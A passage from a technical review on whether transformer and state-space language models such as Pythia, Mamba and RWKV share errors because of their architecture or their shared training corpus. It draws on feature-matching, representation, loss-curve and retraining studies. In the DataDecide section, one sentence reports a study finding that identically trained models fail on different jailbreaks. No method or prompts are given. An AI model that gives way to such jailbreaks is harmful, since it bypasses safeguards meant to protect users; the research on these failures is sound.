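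Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with RWKV-4 at 169 million parameters. Its features matched Pythia's slightly less well than Mamba's did, but the overall pattern was nearly the same. They suspect that the autoencoders' training may explain the difference, and they don't claim that Mamba is closer to a transformer than RWKV is. When they traced how Mamba completes a repeated phrase, they found much the same steps as in a transformer, except that Mamba writes a word into its state one position late.

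### Simple features match best

The average correlation of 0.681 overstates how similar the models are, because simple features raise it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 5. A feature for an opening bracket would score 1, one for website addresses 3, and one for "feelings of togetherness" 5. Simpler features tended to match better. Correlations close to 1 came mostly from features that respond to a single token, while most complex features had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

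More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95. Most of these matches probably reveal little about shared mistakes. Pythia and Mamba have the same tokenizer, and both begin by looking up a separate vector for each token, so a feature for the word "in" is almost guaranteed in any such model.

Two features can respond to the same thing even when their correlation is low. Features for the same complex theme may be active in the same passages but differ in which passages activate them most. When the correlation was below about 0.2, most of the features had no recognisable meaning.

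A complex feature is hard to match in either model, so comparing each feature's match in Mamba with its match in the second Pythia removes much of the effect of complexity. For more than 60% of features, the two correlations differed by less than 0.05. For 90%, the correlation in Mamba was between 0.23 lower and 0.07 higher than in the second Pythia. A minority of features therefore match much less well in Mamba. It would be useful to know whether those features track exact words from much earlier in the text, where the two architectures would be expected to differ.

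The study has two further limits as evidence about shared errors. Autoencoders find only some of the features a model represents, and Wang and colleagues warn that the rare features autoencoders miss may differ between architectures. The study also matched features using ordinary web text. Two features could be active together there but separately on a 10,000-word document or a maths problem, so the study doesn't establish that they would still match on unfamiliar inputs. Repeating the search on such texts would test this.

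The comparison also can't show how much of the similarity comes from training on the Pile. That would require searching a transformer trained on different text.

### How five models arrange the same sentences

A smaller study, *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026), compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers of similar size: Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. Only Mamba and Pythia were trained on the Pile, so the study allows a rough comparison between the effects of sharing a corpus and sharing an architecture.

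The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short inputs, including facts, questions, nonsense and logic puzzles. For each model, they averaged the final-layer vectors over an input's tokens to get one vector per input. Then they measured how often two models had the same nearest neighbour for an input, which is the other input with the most similar vector. The main results exclude code and foreign-language text, leaving 160 inputs in each set.

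| Pairs | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs of transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Four pairs with Mamba | 0.230 | 0.306 |
| Chance | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Of the ten pairs of models, the four that included Mamba ranked lowest on both sets. Mamba and OLMo ranked last, so Mamba and Pythia ranked seventh, eighth or ninth. Gabriel and colleagues don't give the exact score for Mamba and Pythia, but the averages and the lowest score put it between 0.22 and 0.26 on the first set. So although Mamba and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, they were less alike than any two transformers trained on different corpora.

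This suggests that architecture matters more than corpus for how the final layer arranges short texts, but the evidence is limited. All four low pairs contain the same Mamba model, so any peculiarity of that model would affect all of them. Averaging over tokens may also disadvantage Mamba, because its last-token vector separated the categories better than its average did. The researchers also wrote both sets, so their style may have affected the agreement.

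The gap also depends on the layer. Three quarters of the way through the layers, pairs with Mamba agreed almost as often as pairs of transformers, with gaps of only 0.014 and 0.004. Three of the transformers then rearranged the inputs considerably in their last layer, in partly similar ways, while Mamba changed little. These last-layer changes can't fully explain the gap, because Qwen changed even less than Mamba and its pairs with the other transformers still ranked above every pair with Mamba.

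### Different vectors can give the same predictions

A difference in the final layer need not change any prediction. To score the possible next tokens, a model multiplies its final vector, $h$, by an output table, $W$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W M^{-1})(M h) = W h$$

A second model could therefore have final vectors that are stretched in some directions and an output table that compensates for the stretching. It would give each token the same probability as the first model does, but an input's nearest neighbours could differ between the two models.

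A linear map fitted between two models can undo such a change. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted one for every pair, the pairs with Mamba were no longer the weakest, and the map between Mamba and SmolLM2 was the best. Fitted on 128 inputs, that map identified the right one of 32 new inputs 97% of the time. Mamba's vectors may therefore contain much the same information in a different arrangement. However, the test is not very demanding, because many of the 32 inputs differ obviously in topic or form.

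A correspondence between models that is learned from prose may not carry over to symbols. Gabriel and colleagues used prose to fit a space shared by all five models, then tested it on new kinds of text, with ten inputs of each kind. It matched the right input across models 90% of the time for commands and lists but only 30% for mathematical expressions, where chance is 10%. The low score doesn't show that the models have no correspondence for mathematical expressions. Accuracy was also low at first for code and foreign-language text, but including examples in the fitting raised it from 45% to 84%.

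### Does architecture or training shape the final layer?

Larger models trained on the Pile also differ most clearly near the output. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured how varied the vectors of a text's tokens are at each layer. Their measure, effective rank, is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors spread out:

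$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the spread in direction $k$. If the vectors spread equally in two directions, the effective rank is 2. If one direction has 90% of the spread and the other 10%, it is 1.38. Hoang and colleagues divide the result by its largest possible value, so 1 means maximum variety.

The table shows averages over seven datasets for the models with about 2.7 billion parameters. For the last column, Hoang and colleagues replaced most of each model's learned weights with random numbers.

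| Model | Architecture | Highest value in any layer | Output layer | Output layer, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Transformer | 0.383 | 0.349 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.525 | 0.486 | 0.231 |
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 0.606 | 0.186 | 0.679 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | State-space | 0.488 | 0.180 | 0.732 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Hybrid | 0.536 | 0.160 | 0.623 |

Pythia's vectors keep about 91% of their peak variety at the output, while Mamba's keep only 30%. With random weights, Mamba's keep more than Pythia's, so Mamba's loss of variety comes from training, not from its design alone.

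Pythia and Mamba both learned from the Pile, yet training raised the variety of Pythia's output vectors and lowered that of Mamba's. Training's effect on the final layer must therefore depend on the architecture, the training recipe or both, and not only on the data. Recurrence alone doesn't explain the loss of variety, because two trained DeltaNet-type models kept more than 90% of theirs. Hoang and colleagues note that separating the causes would require models with matched training.

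The reversal may be flawed because the random-weight test also replaced the state-space models' token vectors, but not the transformers'. Hoang and colleagues checked this by treating the token vectors of Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B the same way. Mamba still had the more varied output in every run.

These results are compatible with the close match between features, because two models could have the same features at very different strengths. Making a feature ten times stronger doesn't change its correlation with anything, but it can concentrate most of the spread in one direction and so reduce the effective rank.

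A model whose vectors vary little can still hold the information it needs. Hoang and colleagues gave the models 35 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. They then trained a simple classifier to locate the answer in the list from the last token's vector. At the output layer, the classifier was right 47% of the time for Mamba-2.8B and 86% for Pythia-2.8B, where chance is 9%. It was right 55% of the time for Mamba2-2.7B and 91% for the hybrid, which adds six attention layers to the Mamba2 design and has even less varied vectors. The clearest internal difference relevant to errors therefore appears in exact lookup, where Mamba's answers also fail.

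### Choosing a model for each question

If models with different architectures failed on different kinds of question, a router could send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Gabriel and colleagues built a simple router that used a question's position in the shared space to classify it as factual or arithmetic, then sent it to the model with the best record in that category. The router identified the category correctly 97.9% of the time, but the same model had the best record in both categories, so every question went to that model. They then looked for a type of task on which a weaker model did best, and found none.

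| Task | Questions | Qwen | SmolLM2 | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 24 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 46% |
| Mixed difficulty | 48 | 98% | 100% | 75% | 44% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 30 | 77% | 73% | 40% | 37% |
| Recalling pairs from the prompt | 24 | 100% | 96% | 46% | 54% |

OLMo scored zero on every task because its answers barely changed from one question to the next. Gabriel and colleagues treat this as a fault of that particular checkpoint.

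The failure of routing is weak evidence about whether the models make different mistakes. On three of the four tasks, the best models left almost nothing for another model to correct. On multi-step reasoning, Qwen missed seven questions, and Mamba may have answered some of them correctly even though it scored lower overall. Counting the questions that at least one model got right would show how much a perfect router could gain, but Gabriel and colleagues don't report that count.

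Pythia and Mamba, both trained on the Pile, failed on quite different questions in the mixed-difficulty set. Pythia got none of the 24 arithmetic questions right. Mamba answered 36 of all 48 questions correctly, so even if it got every factual question right, it must have solved at least 12 of the arithmetic ones. The architecture may not be the cause, since a score of zero on both easy and hard arithmetic could come from the prompt or the software. Running both models again with several prompts and in 32-bit precision would be an easy way to check.

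The shared space did not help predict which individual questions a model would get wrong. Its apparent ability to predict Pythia's mistakes came only from separating arithmetic questions from factual ones. Gabriel and colleagues found no significant signal among the factual questions, though Pythia made only three mistakes on one set and five on the other.

### Joining RWKV and Pythia

A more direct way to test whether two models work alike is to feed the output of one model's first layers into the remaining layers of the other. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NinaXander* with instruction-tuned versions of RWKV-4 and Pythia, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both models were trained on the Pile and have the same tokenizer, number of layers and vector length. A small network called an adapter converts one model's vectors into the other's where they join.

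Much of what one model represents can be predicted from the other, although their raw vectors look almost unrelated. Layers at the same depth averaged only 0.05 on a similarity score that ignores rotation and runs from 0 to 1. Yet the adapter could predict 56% of the variance in Pythia's vectors from RWKV's, and 59% in the other direction. By comparison, it recovered only about 70% when it encoded and rebuilt the vectors of a single model. A purely linear map between the two models did nearly as well as the adapter, at 49% and 54% on a sample of layers.

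The joined models could answer questions, but none matched Pythia. The table shows accuracy on two sets of science questions when the switch comes after five layers. In the rows marked "to itself", the vectors pass through the adapter but return to the same model, which shows how much accuracy is lost through the conversion alone.

| Model | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 65.3% | 81.0% |
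| Pythia to itself | 62.2% | 74.8% |
| RWKV, then Pythia | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| Pythia, then RWKV | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| RWKV to itself | 62.8% | 68.5% |
| RWKV alone | 61.8% | 67.0% |

Kotama and colleagues tried both orders and four switching points, and every joined model was significantly less accurate than Pythia on both tests. Only one significantly beat RWKV, with 70.9% on SciQ. That advantage disappeared when they scored each answer by its total log-probability instead of its average per token.

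The joined models did much worse on text unlike the instruction data used to train the adapter. On Wikipedia articles, Pythia followed by RWKV had a perplexity of 45.0, compared with 16.2 for Pythia and 11.3 for RWKV. With a linear map fitted to Wikipedia text, the joined model's perplexity fell to 21.7, so the adapter caused much of the increase in perplexity.

None of this is evidence that RWKV and Pythia make complementary errors. A joined model runs only part of each original, so it doesn't produce both models' answers and can't select the better one. Its low score could come entirely from conversion errors, even if the two originals never missed the same question. Kotama and colleagues leave choosing models with complementary strengths to future work.

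Their released evaluation data should nevertheless allow a direct comparison of the two original models. ARC-Easy has 2,376 questions, and the models' accuracies are close enough that error consistency could be as high as 0.92. Both models would miss about 315 of the same questions if their mistakes were independent, and 824 if RWKV missed everything that Pythia missed. The result would need careful interpretation, because the two models were instruction-tuned on different data, and Pythia's came from a collection that includes both ARC and SciQ.

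## What changes when the data varies and the architecture stays the same?

If Pythia and Mamba, both trained on the Pile, miss the same question, the Pile is the cause only if models trained on other text would have missed different ones. Most of the matched comparisons changed the architecture and kept the corpus, so they can't show whether the data caused a shared mistake. Testing that requires training the same architecture on different text and checking whether the mistake goes away. The agreement they found might survive a change of corpus, as the phases of learning did when Michaelov and colleagues compared transformers trained on the Pile and on OpenWebText.

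### Plotting one loss against another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, made both kinds of swap and measured them on the same scale. Their tool is the loss-to-loss curve. For each snapshot of a model, they plotted its loss on general web text against its loss on a test. Both losses fall as training goes on, and the points trace a curve of the form

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

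where $L_x$ is the loss on web text and $L_y$ the loss on the test. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve.

If Mamba and a transformer lie on the same curve, they have equal test losses whenever their losses on web text are equal, even if one needed far more training to get there. If changing the training corpus moves the curve, a model trained on the new corpus will have a different test loss from one trained on the old corpus, even when their losses on web text are equal. Comparing models at equal loss therefore avoids much of the capability problem.

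Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Mamba models and Llama-style transformers, with up to about 420 million parameters, on three corpora: C4, a filtered web corpus; FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational content; and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. They added public models, including Pythia and the original Mamba, bringing the total to more than 6,000 snapshots. They then measured the area between the curves before and after each swap. Dividing that area by the width of the range they used, 2 bits per byte, gives the average gap.

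| What changed | Area between the curves | Average gap, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Architecture | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Model size, context length or optimizer settings (each) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Changing the corpus moved the curve about 11 times as far as changing the architecture did. Changing the architecture moved it no farther than changing the model size or optimizer settings, whose effects Mayilvahanan and colleagues call negligible.

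The learning rates for Pythia and Mamba differ by a factor of five at 1.4 billion parameters, but this probably doesn't put them on different curves, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the learning rate tenfold without shifting the curve. A better training recipe can still move a model further along its curve, so the two models may not be equally good.

Some smaller choices did shift the curves. One set of public transformers deviated noticeably from the line, perhaps because those models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and back. Removing near-duplicates from the Pile also shifted the curve slightly. Pythia and its deduplicated version would be an imperfect substitute for two training runs that differ only in seed, because their data differs enough to affect even average losses.

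### Do the architectures have the same strengths?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual Mamba and Llama models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The table lists the larger pair's losses (lower is better) on five tests, with Mamba's first.

| Training corpus | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 5.06 and 5.26 | 5.27 and 5.73 | 3.01 and 3.02 | 2.14 and 2.24 | 3.94 and 3.96 |
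| The Pile | 5.58 and 5.55 | 6.07 and 5.96 | 3.23 and 3.26 | 4.51 and 4.46 | 4.14 and 4.18 |
| C4 | 5.69 and 5.63 | 6.34 and 6.25 | 2.94 and 2.95 | 5.04 and 5.33 | 3.73 and 3.76 |

On average, switching the architecture changes a test's loss by 0.10, and switching the corpus changes it by 0.67. MMLU accounts for much of the 0.67. Without MMLU, the averages are 0.09 and 0.34, so switching the corpus still changes the loss nearly four times as much.

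The corpus also changes which tests a model is good at. Models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same average loss over the five tests, between 4.68 and 4.78. But those trained on C4 do better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which cover everyday situations, and worse on the school and science questions in MMLU and ARC. Both architectures show this pattern. Across the tests, Mamba trained on C4 performs much more like Llama trained on C4 than like Mamba trained on the Pile.

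Each pair of Llama and Mamba models has equal loss on new text from its own training corpus, but Mamba has a higher loss on text from the Pile. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 4.02 on the Pile, compared with 3.89 for Llama. For the pair trained on C4, the losses are 4.13 and 4.05. The gaps are slightly wider for the smaller pairs. The Pile includes a lot of code and technical documents, and a model that never trained on such material may rely more on copying from earlier in the document, which attention does better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't test that explanation.

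### What equal losses leave open

None of this shows that Llama and Mamba fail on the same questions, because two models on the same curve can have equal average losses but get different questions wrong.

The losses Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured also cover only the correct answer, whereas a model's choice depends on how that answer compares with the wrong options. Two models could both give the correct answer a probability of 0.3. If the strongest wrong option gets 0.4 from one model and 0.2 from the other, the first gets the question wrong and the second gets it right. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge followed the predicted curve closely even though its accuracy there never rose above chance.

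In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four commercial language models answered questions about ten features of 300 writing systems. The models tended to credit scripts with the same features too often or too rarely, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 across the ten features. Their accuracies on individual scripts correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58, though part of that drop is probably noise, since each script's accuracy rests on few answers. Even so, anyone who saw only the higher figures would overestimate how often the models go wrong on the same script.

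The large shifts between corpora show that data changes the probabilities models give to particular answers, because an average can't move unless some of the values behind it move. The small shifts between architectures are harder to interpret because larger changes could cancel out, as they did for the transformer and the recurrent model that had equal overall loss but different losses on repeated phrases. The tests in the table are also short, so they would miss the phone-book failures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the matching curves mean that the models behave alike.

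### Changing the pronouns near the end of training

Two corpora differ in thousands of ways, so swapping one for the other can't identify which text caused a mistake. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues ran a more precise experiment by changing one feature of Pythia's training text. They took Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on deduplicated data, and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7%, from a saved checkpoint. They kept the documents and their order the same but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%, with the same change.

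Each altered model has a nearly ideal control in the original model, because the two share an architecture, the first 79% or 93% of training and the order of the text. Biderman and colleagues compared them on WinoBias and on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs.

In the WinoBias test, the model is given a sentence containing two occupations and chooses which of two pronouns could replace one of them. The score is the share of sentences in which the model chooses the stereotyped pronoun, so 0.5 means no bias. The score fell at all four model sizes, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one.

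On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences also fell at every model size, most of all in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. These scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Performance on LAMBADA barely changed, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the drop.

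When the average score falls, some individual answers must have changed. A drop from 0.60 to 0.50, for example, means the model changed its preference on at least 10% of the sentences. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that training text causes particular biased answers.

These scores are weaker evidence that the models unlearned the stereotypes, because an altered model might prefer "her" everywhere. If half the sentences have a feminine stereotyped answer, a model that always chose "her" would score exactly 0.5 and look unbiased, even if it still associated men more with mechanics than with receptionists. The largest model's score fell below 0.5, which needs further explanation, and comparing the changes for masculine and feminine occupations separately would help to find it.

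Repeating the experiment with Mamba would test whether the two architectures share this bias because they were trained on the same text. If the same pronoun swap changed Mamba's answers on the same sentences, the data would be a common cause. If it changed them on different sentences, the two models would have learned different things from the same pronouns.

### Rare numbers and wrong products

Another experiment in the Pythia study links the corpus to particular wrong answers, this time without altering any text. Biderman and colleagues asked the models to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. For each snapshot, they counted how often the first number had appeared in the training text so far, then compared accuracy for the most frequent tenth of numbers with accuracy for the least frequent tenth. The table gives this difference in percentage points for prompts with four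 solved examples.

| Parameters | After 9% of training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 75.6 |

In the large models, how often a number appears in the training data predicts quite well which products the model will get wrong. Small models rarely get any product right, so frequency can't make much difference to their accuracy.

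If frequency is the cause, Mamba and RWKV-4 should fail on many of the same multiplication problems, because both were trained on the Pile and each number appeared nearly equally often in their training data. But frequent numbers also tend to be easier to multiply. Multiplying by 10 is simpler than multiplying by 87, whatever the corpus. Only training on a second corpus with different number frequencies could separate the two causes, by showing whether the errors change with the frequencies.

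### Twenty-five corpora and one architecture

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of models for studying the effect of data alone. Its 1,050 transformers share one design and cover every combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The largest models were trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Some corpora come from different sources, while others are variants of the same one, for example with the computer code or Reddit posts removed, or with a stricter quality filter.

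Magnusson and colleagues tested whether a small experiment can predict which corpus will produce the best large model. They scored models trained on different corpora on ten multiple-choice tests. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the corpus that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. If the differences between corpora were only noise, this figure would be about 50%. The effects of data are therefore stable enough to carry over to models almost seven times as large.

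However, accuracy also varies considerably between seeds. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds in the 1-billion-parameter models reached two percentage points on most tests, so two runs on identical data would typically differ by almost three points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large variation between seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied even when the researchers kept the text in the same order and changed only the starting weights. A gap of two or three points between single models trained on two different corpora may therefore have nothing to do with the data.

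Magnusson and colleagues report accuracy but not agreement, so their study doesn't show how far errors diverge when only the corpus changes. The closest item-by-item evidence covers only safety failures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models made by repeating a DataDecide run from its own seed matched the original's safety failures only slightly better than another run on the same corpus did.

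The released models would allow a much fuller answer. The 75 models with 1 billion parameters form 2,775 pairs. In 75 of these pairs the models differ only in seed, and in the other 2,700 they also differ in corpus. Comparing error consistency between the two groups would show how much agreement a change of corpus removes. Using only pairs with similar accuracy would avoid the capability problem.

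Three of the corpora would allow a better test because they blend Dolma 1.7 with DCLM-Baseline, taking 25%, 50% or 75% of the text from DCLM-Baseline. If specific documents cause shared mistakes, a model trained on pure Dolma should agree less with the blends as the share of DCLM-Baseline grows. If agreement stayed flat, the general kind of text or the task itself would be a better explanation. The versions without code or Reddit could show which questions depend on those sources.

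Researchers may not need to collect the models' answers again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DataDecide*, a web page about the suite, describes a record of right and wrong answers to 37,553 questions, enough that the margin of error for a typical error consistency would be below 0.01. But comparing corpora requires separate answers from each model, and the page lists only one "subject", or model, in its data. If the record doesn't separate the answers by model, someone would have to run the models again.

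### Varying both at once

Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied both corpus and architecture but published the models' losses without their answers. The Falcon comparison measured agreement between models, but their training data also differed, and it is uncertain how. Nobody seems to have published a study that trains transformers and recurrent models on each of several corpora and reports which questions each model missed.

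The closest recent experiment uses very small corpora and only transformers. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with the BabyLM corpus, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and other text. They trained Llama, GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 10 million or 37 million words from each corpus and repeated every run with a second seed.

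They tested grammar with BLiMP and also used Entity Tracking, in which a text describes objects being moved between boxes and the model has to pick the correct description of the result. The table shows the BabyLM model's score minus its Britannica counterpart's, in percentage points, for the first seed and then the second.

| Model | Words | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10 million | +8.2, +8.0 | −8.4, −8.1 |
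| GPT-2 | 10 million | +7.7, +8.2 | −8.0, −16.5 |
| GPT-J | 10 million | +6.0, +7.2 | −12.3, −4.6 |
| Llama | 37 million | +8.8, +8.8 | −2.3, −1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 37 million | +10.2, +9.6 | −13.7, +7.4 |

Training on BabyLM gives higher grammar scores in every comparison, by 6 to 10 points, whatever the architecture or seed. It also gave higher scores in all ten of the comparisons that Vaira and colleagues made between smaller models, some of which they trained partly to imitate the larger ones.

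Training on Britannica gave the higher score in 18 of the 20 Entity Tracking comparisons, but the margin varied widely. With 37 million words, GPT-2 scored 13.7 points higher when trained on Britannica with one seed, and 7.4 points higher when trained on BabyLM with another. That 21-point swing is larger than any difference between the architectures, so a study with one seed could easily have mistaken an effect of the seed for an effect of architecture.

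The corpora differ in too many ways to tell which difference helps with Entity Tracking. The average Britannica article in the smaller sample has 1,089 words, while the average BabyLM document has fewer than nine, which makes long, connected passages a plausible cause. Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, and BabyLM produced 37% more tokens from the same number of words. To check whether the difference in tokens explained the contrast, Vaira and colleagues trained some of the models for equally long on both corpora, and the contrast remained.

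Tracking objects as they move between boxes resembles the swapping tasks on which both transformers and Mamba must fail once sequences are long enough. On shorter sequences, the training text can evidently make a large difference. A recurrent model that does badly on such a test may therefore do so because of its training data rather than its architecture.

The effect of a corpus can also depend on the kind of model. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compared training on speech to children with training on Wikipedia, for next-word predictors and models that fill in blanks. On Zorro, a grammar test, the next-word predictors did better after training on speech to children, while the blank-filling models gained only modestly. On BLiMP, the choice of corpus made no significant difference to either. These models differ in their training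 task as well as their design, but the result suggests that a corpus effect measured on transformers may not be the same in Mamba.

To measure directly how training data affects which questions a model gets wrong, it would be enough to train Mayilvahanan and colleagues' two architectures on each of their three corpora, with two seeds per combination, and record every answer. The 12 models are small enough to train cheaply, but the questions would have to be easier than ARC-Challenge, where the models' answers would be nearly random and there would be little agreement to explain.
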